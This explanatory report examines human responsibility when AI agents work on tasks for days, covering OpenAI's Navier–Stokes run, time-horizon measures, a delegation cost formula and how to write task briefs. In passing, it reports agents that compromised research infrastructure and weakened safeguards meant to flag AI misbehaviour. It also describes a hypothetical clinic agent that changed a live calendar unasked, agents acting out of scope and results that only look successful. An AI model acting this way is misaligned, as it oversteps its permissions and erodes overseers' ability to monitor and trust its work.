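# Human responsibility when an AI agent works on a task for days

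## What a days-long run is and what "responsible" means

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to pursue a goal over many steps. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can now continue work over several days, given suitable software around the model. A days-long run is agent work that lasts a day or more by the clock, with little or no human input. People set the task at the start and judge the result at the end. In between, the agent makes many decisions that no person sees, and if the outcome is bad, it can be hard to say who should answer for it.

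In September 2026 OpenAI used agents in this way on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether a motion that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. On Navier–Stokes, some groups had the task of proving that the motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first settled a similar but easier question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, after about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes,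 gave them the Euler result, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. They also had Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group, and used these in new prompts.

About 88 hours after the first launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that the fluid's motion can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI published the result on 8 September and said it did not intend to claim the prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost "millions of dollars" and that an argument over credit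 followed.

The agents found the proof, but people picked the problem, decided which versions of it to try, moved computing power when one line of work looked promising, and decided to publish. People also stepped in several times, so the agents did not work unattended for the full 88 hours. This makes the case one of the more closely steered examples of a days-long run.

### Three measures of length

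The simplest measure of a run is clock time, which here was 88 hours. A supervisor can use it to judge how long an agent could be doing the wrong thing before anyone checks.

A second measure is the time a skilled human would need for the same task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses it in its best-known statistic, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated time horizons of up to 27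 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and they found it doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

Twenty-seven hours is how long the work would take a person, which is more than three working days. The agent may need far less or far more time, and at its 50% horizon it fails half the time, so the figure does not show that the model can be left alone for 27 hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is necessarily shorter and probably more useful to someone handing over real work.

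The growth in time horizons is well established, but "27 hours" is also a loose estimate that holds for one kind of work. METR (2026) warned in January that its error bars had historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction and were getting worse as models became too capable for the test. It also reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times lower than for software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks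 hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The third measure is the agent-workday, which is eight hours of agent running time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The count includes subagents (agents started by other agents), many of which run at the same time.

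Suppose ten agents run for one full day:

10 agents × 24 hours = 240 agent-hours

240 agent-hours ÷ 8 = 30 agent-workdays

Only one calendar day has passed. If each agent spent it on small, separate repairs to a program, the organisation has many small repairs rather than the result of a thirty-day project. The total of thirty agent-workdays is no evidence that any of the ten could have completed such a project, because ten agents stuck in a loop would have reached the same total.

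If all 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run had worked for the whole 88 hours, which is an upper limit, they would have used 110,000 agent-workdays. The Euler result took about 625, but this difference doesn't show that the Navier–Stokes problem was 176 times as hard. Agent-workdays are useful for estimating what a run will cost. Human time is a better, though imperfect, guide to how much an assessor will have to judge afterwards.

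Companies use these units side by side, which helps explain the confusion. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users had made a request that would take a person more than an hour, which is a measure of human time. It also uses running time, and describes the heaviest users inside OpenAI as running many hours of agent work in a single day.

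### Who decides, and when

A more ordinary case makes the people easier to tell apart. Suppose a payroll manager has an agent move the records of 4,000 employees from an old computer system to a new one over a long weekend. The manager is the task-giver, who decides what the agent should do and writes the brief, which sets out the goal, limits, permissions, budget and what counts as finished. On Tuesday an accountant, the assessor, compares the old totals with the new ones to judge whether the result is sound and worth using. The company is the deploying organisation, since it runs the agent for its own purposes and gives it access to its systems. Another firm, the developer, trained the model or built the agent product. The 4,000 employees are the people affected. They had no say in the run and may not know it took place.

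One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI was both the developer and the deploying organisation, and its staff set the task and judged the result. The people affected included Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem and had their own result.

People make decisions mostly at six points. Someone chooses to hand the work over, someone writes the brief, and someone supervises the run or decides that nobody will. The assessor then checks whether the work matches the agent's report, and accepts it or sends it back. Finally, the company uses the work by paying wages from the new records. Accepting work and using it are separate decisions. For example, OpenAI accepted its agents' proof as a solution but chose not to put it forward for the prize.

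These decisions do not always come in that order. If the payroll manager connects the agent to the bank on Friday, so that wages go out as soon as it finishes, the company has already decided to accept and use a result that nobody has seen. Xu and colleagues note that a program, a human or another model can verify an agent's work, during the run or after it. Even when a person leaves the checking to a machine, somebody must still decide which verdict is good enough.

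The agent decides everything else, including which records to move first, what to do with a missing date, whether an odd entry is an error, and when to stop and ask. Some of these choices can affect an employee's pay as much as anything in the brief.

### Four senses of responsibility

The survey by Xu and colleagues describes an agent that takes on delegated work as "accountable for the result". Engineers can use the word this way without much harm because they only need a system whose output they can test against the task. But accountability usually means a duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. An agent can produce an explanation, but it cannot lose its job, pay damages or give up a licence.

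"Responsible" is looser still, and people arguing about a failed run often use it in different senses without noticing. Suppose the payroll agent reads blank overtime fields as zero, and 400 people receive too little. Then four statements could all be true:

- The payroll manager is responsible for getting wages right, because that is the manager's job.
- The agent is responsible for the short payments, because its reading of the blank fields caused them.
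- The accountant, who signed off without opening the comparison, is responsible in the sense of being open to blame.
- The company is responsible for the missing wages, because the law obliges it to pay them.

Each kind of responsibility can exist without the others. A manager who falls ill on Friday, after leaving a careful brief and a competent deputy, still has the job of getting wages right, but did not cause the error and deserves no blame for it. A clerk who left the overtime fields blank years ago, as the rules then allowed, helped cause the error but is not responsible in any other sense. The accountant would be open to blame for signing unread totals even in a month when they happened to be right and nobody was harmed or owed compensation. The sole owner of a business may personally owe the wages even after doing everything a careful employer could do.

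When a person delegates to an agent, much of the causal responsibility passes to the agent. Blame does not obviously pass with it, and some philosophers argue that a harm can then fall into a "responsibility gap", where no person can fairly be blamed because the machine chose the act. The job of seeing that the work gets done properly normally stays with the person, and it can last much longer than the run. Xu and colleagues use the term "work persistence" for the difference between work that closes on delivery and work that stays open while others review it or later events reopen it. The payroll agent finishes on Monday night, but the manager remains responsible at least until payday, and probably until the year's tax returns are in.

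### How much the agent leaves to the human

How far people can meet these responsibilities during a run depends on what the agent allows them to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role and illustrates each with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

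| Level | User's role | How the work goes | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches or summarises on request | Control everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the work, and talk often | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expert advice | Pause the agent, comment and request changes |
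| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs a password or wants consent to a consequential action | Answer, approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The first two roles need a person at hand for most of the work, which a days-long run rules out almost by definition. The human can still be an approver or an observer, or a consultant if the brief includes checkpoints, which are planned moments when the agent reports or waits for a decision. The staff behind the Navier–Stokes run were closest to consultants because they redirected the agents with new prompts, although OpenAI does not report that the agents asked for advice.

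Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple job. This matters for responsibility because somebody chose how little the human would have to do. Higher levels do save time, though. An agent that stops at two in the morning to consult its task-giver may wait until nine for an answer, and over a four-day run those hours add up. Feng and colleagues still think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a better argument for it where the agent works in a closed environment, or where a user's interventions would make the result worse.

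People do not yet seem to leave agents alone as much as level 5 would allow. OpenAI looked at its researchers' successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and found that over half involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier produced that figure, which excludes tasks with unclear outcomes and does not show whether the agents would have failed without help. Still, people intervened on tasks equal to at most one working day for a person, and they were unusually experienced with agents.

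Two features of the scheme matter when deciding who is responsible for a run. First, the "user" may be an AI. Feng and colleagues count anything that issues the initial request as a user, so an agent that consults its user may be consulting another agent, with no person involved. Second, the levels describe only what happens after the request is made. An observer at level 5 can do little during the run beyond reading a log and switching the agent off, but if that observer also assigned the task, the same person chose to give the work to an agent and decided what it could access.

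## Deciding what to hand over

Before an agent makes any decisions of its own, a person has to decide that an agent should do the work. The agent may later pass parts of the job to subagents, but it did not choose the job. If the run goes badly, somebody has to explain the decision to use an agent first. In the payroll case, the company could reasonably ask its manager why an agent was suitable for moving 4,000 employees' records, what the manager knew about its chances of success, and what would have happened to people's wages if it had failed.

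Whether a manager had good reasons to hand a task to an agent depends on what the manager could have known at the time, not on how the run turned out. The relevant facts are how often agents succeed at this kind of work, how easily somebody could spot a failure, and how much harm a missed failure would do.

AI laboratories have the best figures on how often agents succeed, because their staff give agents long tasks every day and the laboratories can analyse the records. Most other users have less experience with agents and should probably expect lower success rates.

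### What researchers keep for themselves

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, for example, staff temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output to see what researchers delegate, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The scheme divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning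 was still a minimal share of the output.

This is only weak evidence that people do the planning, because OpenAI counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. A decision to abandon a line of research can take one sentence while the code for a single experiment runs to thousands of lines, so agents could make many important choices without using many tokens.

Some delegation also happens without anyone clearly deciding on it. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at this, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Each researcher had asked an agent instead of a colleague. If the agents' advice was bad, it would be hard to say who decided to rely on it.

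The part of the work that people keep may also be shrinking. In interviews for a second OpenAI report, published in November, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

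### How often delegated work succeeds

OpenAI's November report also estimates how often agents finish a task with no human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), this rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

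OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because an intern can have help and the 35% excludes any task where a person stepped in.

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. The other 75% of these coding tasks include work that an agent finished after a person answered a question or corrected a mistake, so the summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) overstates the problem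 when it counts them all as failures.

The automated classifier that judged success for OpenAI's September report was an agent. OpenAI dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The report also left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which can greatly change the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are likely to be most common in work that is hard to check, where a task-giver most needs to know the rate.

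OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so its success rates don't continue the September series. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October. A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code, and never improve. If monitoring makes up a fifth of what people delegate, the overall rate is about 36%:

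0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 35.8%

If monitoring grows to three fifths, the rate rises to about 57%:

0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 25% = 57.4%

The figures can improve even if the agents don't, because people learn which tasks to give them. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, since a four-hour monitoring task and a four-hour coding task fall in the same band. The figures could also understate the agents' improvement if the tasks within each band became harder. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating more high-level work over time.

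Some of the improvement is almost certainly real, since METR's time horizons, which do not depend on what researchers choose to delegate, also grew quickly over this period. But the 46% partly measures how well OpenAI's researchers choose tasks, a skill that a company does not get by buying the same agent.

Other evidence also suggests caution. Anthropic's Economic Index report, which covers Claude's use across many occupations, found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the organisation tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths models handled in real work inside OpenAI and Google with those extrapolated from benchmark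 scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than test tasks, but this one is large enough to make a benchmark alone a poor basis for planning a run.

### How much of the work Claude leads

OpenAI's success rates cover only work that someone chose to delegate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

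Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that goes from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it does the work with no human involvement. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4 it leads, completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person only supervises. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. So for roughly two thirds of the work, Claude did a substantial part but a person still did more than supervise.

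To get these figures, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate instances of Claude assigned the automation levels.

Using separate instances prevents one from grading its own notes, but they may share blind spots. For instance, they might all give too much credit to the model that wrote the code and too little to the engineer who noticed in conversation that the plan was wrong. The figure for work that Claude "leads" is also sensitive to where the raters draw the line, because so much work sits just below it. A modest improvement across many kinds of task could have moved them over the line within a few months, which might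 explain part of the jump from under 1% to 26%.

As The Rundown AI notes, the index weights tasks by human working time. It therefore gives little weight to quick but important choices. If a researcher spends one hour choosing an experiment and 39 hours building and running it, Claude could lead 97.5% of the work without helping to choose the experiment.

Outsiders can't yet determine how far AI has taken over the work. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. These findings support the view that delegation is useful to Anthropic,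 but they don't show which decisions people gave up to get that benefit.

### A delegation sum

A task-giver with a rough success rate can estimate whether handing over a task is worth it. One way is to count everything in hours of human work:

**net gain = pV − B − C − (1 − p)mL**

- *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds without help.
- *V* is the value of a successful result, here the time a person would have spent on the task.
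- *B* is the time it takes to write the brief.
- *C* is the time it takes to check the result.
- *m* is the chance that a failure slips past the check.
- *L* is the cost of a failure that slips past.

The term *pV* is the work the agent saves on average. The task-giver spends effort on briefing and checking whether or not the agent succeeds. The last term is the average loss from missed failures. The agent fails with probability 1 − p, the assessor misses the failure with probability m, and the loss is then L. A failure that the assessor catches adds no further loss, because the person then does the task by hand, as they would have without the agent.

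Take a six-hour task, with OpenAI's October success rate of 35% for that length. Suppose the brief takes half an hour and the check takes an hour, one failure in ten slips through, and each of those costs ten hours to put right:

0.35 × 6 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.65 × 0.1 × 10 = 2.1 − 1.5 − 0.65 = −0.05

The task-giver loses three minutes, roughly breaking even. These numbers are invented, apart from the success rate and the rough length of the task, so changing them one at a time is more useful than relying on this result.

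| Change | Net gain in hours |
|---|---|
| None | −0.05 |
| Success rate rises from 35% to 45% | +0.65 |
| Value rises from 6 hours to 8 | +0.65 |
| Briefing falls from 30 minutes to 15 | +0.20 |
| Checking falls from 1 hour to 30 minutes | +0.45 |
| Missed failures fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 | +0.28 |
| Cost of a missed failure falls from 10 hours to 5 | +0.28 |
| Cost of a missed failure rises from 10 hours to 100 | −5.90 |

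Shortening the check saves time but lets more failures through. If half an hour of checking misses one failure in five, the result is −0.20, worse than before. With no check, every failure gets through and the loss is 4.9 hours. Checking can also take too long. A two-hour check that catches everything gives −0.40, because the extra hour is more than the time saved by preventing errors. If a missed failure wasted 100 hours instead of ten, that extra hour would be well worth spending.

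This makes checking a large part of the work of delegating. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

A higher success rate doesn't always make a task more worth delegating. OpenAI's agents succeed more often on two-to-four-hour tasks (46%), but these tasks leave less time to save. For a three-hour task with the same briefing and checking times, the result is −0.66. Halving both times raises it to +0.09. Short tasks are worth delegating mainly when they are quick to explain and check.

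### What the sum leaves out

The most important omission is human help. The sum treats a task as a failure if anyone intervenes, although people had stepped in on over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks earlier in the year. If that pattern still holds, successes with help are at least as common as the 35% without it. Suppose, more cautiously, that another 30% of tasks succeed after an hour of help. Each saves five hours, and only 35% of tasks now fail:

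2.1 + 0.3 × 5 − 1.5 − 0.35 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.75

This turns a tiny loss into a gain of nearly two hours. It may help explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents so highly despite the modest success rates. In a hypothetical survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents. An agent that needs help can still be very useful if someone is there to help. The payroll manager who starts a run on Friday evening and leaves for the weekend should use the unassisted success rate.

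Assessors also reject good work by mistake. If they reject one good result in ten, the average saving falls from 2.1 hours to 1.89, and the original sum comes to −0.26.

Computing costs are missing too. EconoTimes reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If an hour of skilled work costs $150, the median equals 16 hours of labour a day. These figures cover all of a researcher's agents rather than one task, and OpenAI's own cost may be lower, but a company paying list prices can't ignore the expense.

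The sum also combines gains and losses that fall on different people, which is a harder problem. The payroll manager saves the six hours, while an employee whose wages are short may miss a rent payment. A manager who counts only the company's time in *L* will overestimate the value of delegating. Including the employees' losses helps, but it doesn't settle whether the manager may take that risk on behalf of people who had no say.

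### Work that is easy to check or undo

Rearranging the sum gives the lowest success rate at which delegation pays:

**break-even p = (B + C + mL) ÷ (V + mL)**

The table gives this rate for a six-hour task with a half-hour brief. An "easy" check takes six minutes and misses one failure in 100. A "moderate" check takes an hour and misses one in ten, and a "hard" check takes three hours and misses three in ten.

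| Cost of a missed failure | Easy to check | Moderate | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10% | 27% | 62% |
| 10 hours | 11% | 36% | 72% |
| 100 hours | 23% | 72% | 93% |
| 1,000 hours | 66% | 96% | 99% |

An agent's success rate isn't enough to decide whether to hand over a task. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time is good enough for an easily checked task even when a missed failure wastes 100 hours, but not for a task that is hard to check, even if a missed failure wastes only two. A success rate of 79% is also well below what is needed when checks are poor and a mistake wastes 100 hours.

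Reversibility matters because it limits the harm from a missed failure. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from a collection of AI-generated mathematics after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Other mathematicians may have lost time on them, but the company could retract the papers. Some damage is much harder to contain. In an incident OpenAI described later that month, two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Weakening such safeguards makes failures in other runs more likely to go unnoticed, so the harm caused by the original task is hard to estimate.

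During a run that lasts days, the agent may also do something irreversible before anyone checks the result. An assessor on Tuesday can't stop a payment that went out on Sunday. Every such failure therefore counts as missed in the calculation (m = 1), however good the later check is. With the original figures, this raises the break-even success rate from 36% to 72%.

Task-givers can often avoid this by handing over only part of a job. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use, the one step that could affect everyone else. The payroll manager could do the same by letting the agent build the new records in a copy of the system that has no connection to the bank, leaving the original untouched. The agent would still save most of the weekend's work, and an error in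 the overtime fields would take the accountant an afternoon to fix instead of leaving 400 people underpaid.

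## Writing the task: goal, limits and what counts as finished

The brief is the best chance a person has to influence a run that nobody will watch closely, and a short brief leaves many decisions to the agent. A payroll manager who wants the agent to work only on a copy of the records, for example, has to say so in the brief.

A hypothetical clinic has 40,000 appointments a year, and patients miss 4,800 of them (12%). The practice manager gives an agent access to the booking system and five days to "reduce missed appointments".

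The agent first needs to know what counts as a missed appointment. The booking system marks a slot as missed if the doctor saw nobody in it, and the agent adopts that definition on the first morning. On the second day it finds that patients with poor transport, who live far from a bus route and have no car, hold 8,000 of the appointments. They miss 30% of them, while everyone else misses 7.5%:

8,000 × 30% + 32,000 × 7.5% = 2,400 + 2,400 = 4,800

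Overbooking is an old remedy for no-shows, so the agent books these patients two to a slot. Their 8,000 appointments now take up 4,000 slots. If the two patients' absences are independent, both miss the appointment 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), which leaves 360 slots empty instead of 2,400. The clinic's official count of missed appointments falls from 4,800 to 2,760, a cut of 42.5%.

As many patients miss their appointments as before. Both patients turn up in 49% of the shared slots (0.7 × 0.7), or 1,960 times a year, and somebody who struggled to reach the clinic has to wait or go home unseen. The agent has done what the manager asked. It applied the new rule to the live calendar on the fourth day because it had access and nobody had told it not to.

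### What goes into a brief

A full brief states the task's purpose, deliverable, constraints, permissions, budget, acceptance tests and stopping conditions. It also names an owner and lists the decisions the agent should refer back to a person. The agent has to fill in most of what the brief leaves out, and it may not say that it has.

The purpose is the reason for wanting the work. Without a stated purpose, the agent picks whatever goal fits the wording. The clinic's manager might want to save doctors' time or to keep sick people in treatment, and double-booking saves time but makes it harder to keep people in treatment.

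If the brief doesn't name a deliverable, the agent decides how far to go, from writing a page of advice to changing a calendar. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a 25-hour run in which an agent built a design tool of about 30,000 lines of code. Choi wrote the specification in a file the agent could reread. It listed the deliverables and "non-goals", to stop the agent building "something impressive but wrong".

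Constraints limit how an agent may do a task. Without them, it may treat any method that works as acceptable. Constraints should also specify what the agent may act on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that operate software services, found that unclear targets caused more wrong actions than loosely worded intentions. Naming the exact resource was the easiest precaution a user could take.

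Permissions are what the agent's account can do. If nobody sets them for the task, the agent decides how much of its existing access to use. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports out-of-scope action rates of 60–77% on shared systems, such as those that direct traffic between servers. Wide permissions also contributed to some of the real incidents discussed later.

Without a budget, the agent decides when more work is no longer worthwhile. Zen's (2026) practitioner's handbook, *Long-Running Agents*, gives the token counts for one large code-restructuring job. At list prices, the job would have cost between $262 and $1,465, depending on the model. In *Slow AI*, Nielsen (2025) suggests showing the user a "run contract" before launch, with a time range, a spending cap, a definition of done and a list of things the system will not do.

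An acceptance test is a check, set before the run, that the result must pass. Without one, the agent chooses how to measure its own success, possibly after seeing what it has produced. The clinic's agent judged its success by the number of empty slots, which double-booking was bound to reduce.

Stopping conditions cover failure as well as success. If the brief only allows the task to end in success, an agent with an impossible task may produce something that just looks like success. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes software in which a run can end as "done", with a list of gaps, or as "asking". "Done" means that nothing is waiting for a human.

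The task-giver should also list the decisions the agent should bring back to them, because the agent will otherwise make them all itself. Saying that questions are welcome also helps. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which tested models on shortened versions of 500 software problems, the models never asked for the missing details unless the prompt told them to.

Finally, the brief needs a named owner who answers questions during the run and can stop it. Without one, the agent decides whom to tell about a problem, or carries on without telling anyone. Ferreira's theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "owner" for whoever keeps an agent running and can shut it down, who may not be the person it works for. At the clinic, a software supplier might control the off-switch while the manager has the authority to decide when to use it. The brief should include contact details for both.

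### Why no brief is complete

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, in which a principal, such as an employer, engages an agent to act on their behalf. In theory, the two could sign a complete contract that covers what the agent should do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts are incomplete and argues that instructions to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. People can't think of every situation, planning for the ones they do think of takes time, and some conditions are too hard to describe or verify. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

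Their example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Such contracts work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A receptionist told to reduce missed appointments would probably know not to make life harder for patients without cars, and would also have to face those patients in the waiting room. Today's agents have learned many of these customs from human writing, but the person assigning a task can't be sure which ones they will apply.

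*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses agency costs, a concept the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in 1976. These costs are the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on giving assurances, and the "residual loss" that remains because the agent still makes different decisions than the principal would have. This loss doesn't depend on a conflict of interest. An agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close customers' complaints without resolving them, although it gains nothing by doing so. Giving the agent wider powers saves the principal reviewing time but raises the residual loss.

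A task-giver therefore has to choose how incomplete to leave the brief. Extra drafting adds to *B*, the briefing time in the delegation sum. It should also raise the chance of success or reduce the harm from a missed failure, but at some point another hour of drafting saves less than an hour.

That point comes later for long runs, because the agent meets more gaps and builds more on each guess. Suppose it meets one gap an hour and guesses correctly 98% of the time. The chance that every guess is right is 89% after six hours (0.98⁶) but only 9% after five days (0.98¹²⁰). These invented figures exaggerate the problem by assuming that the guesses are independent and that the agent never catches a mistake. But a wrong guess on the first morning can also spoil correct work done later. Nearly everything the clinic's agent did depended on its definition of a missed appointment.

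Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much a late correction helps. They removed a piece of information from each task, supplied it at a fixed point in the run, and counted how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. In one set of tool-using tasks, agents' success rate was 80% when they had a clear goal from the start and 40% when they never got one. When they learned the goal 10% of the way through, the rate was 78%. It fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% at 70% of the way, no better than never learning it.

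This steep decline appeared in only one of three sets of tasks. In a set of software repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% without it. In simulated office work, the timing made no clear difference. The longest task took about 121 actions, far fewer than a run of several days would take. Wasted work grew with delay in all three sets, so that finding seems safer to apply to longer runs.

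### What agents do with the gaps

People often give agents incomplete instructions. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, and an agent could have worked out 52% of these from the project itself.

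They illustrate this with an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. But the shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so retrying them would charge those customers twice.

Liu and colleagues then built 64 tasks of this kind. The instruction covered at most two of each task's five requirements, and the agent could find the rest in the project's files or by running experiments. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64% to 11%, and reached only 30% after four attempts with feedback from a simulated user. The researchers also had three models write a plan before starting, but none of them succeeded more often.

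The tasks are harsher than most real work because the researchers deliberately removed most of the requirements, but agents could still find the missing information. Agents told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs scored 16 to 34 points higher than agents told to follow it literally. Including this guidance in a brief takes almost no effort, though the comparison doesn't show how agents behave when they're told neither.

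The type of gap in the instructions matters too. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made their goals, context or constraints vague or left them out. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions), for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and kept to its constraints, including any that the researchers had removed from the instructions.

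| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| No context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that were given no goal mostly failed to finish, which an assessor would notice. Agents that were given no constraints finished as often as usual but almost always broke a rule they had never seen. Although this isn't disobedience, it is harder to detect than a failure to finish because the work looks complete.

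Letting agents ask questions doesn't solve this. Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have done if each one that asked a question had received the full instructions. With a missing goal, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing constraints, it would have reached only 3.2%, because few agents asked. Agents soon get stuck without a goal, but a missing limit gives them no reason to stop and ask. These runs lasted at most five minutes, but a longer run wouldn't make an unstated rule easier to see. A task-giver who is short of time should probably write the limits first.

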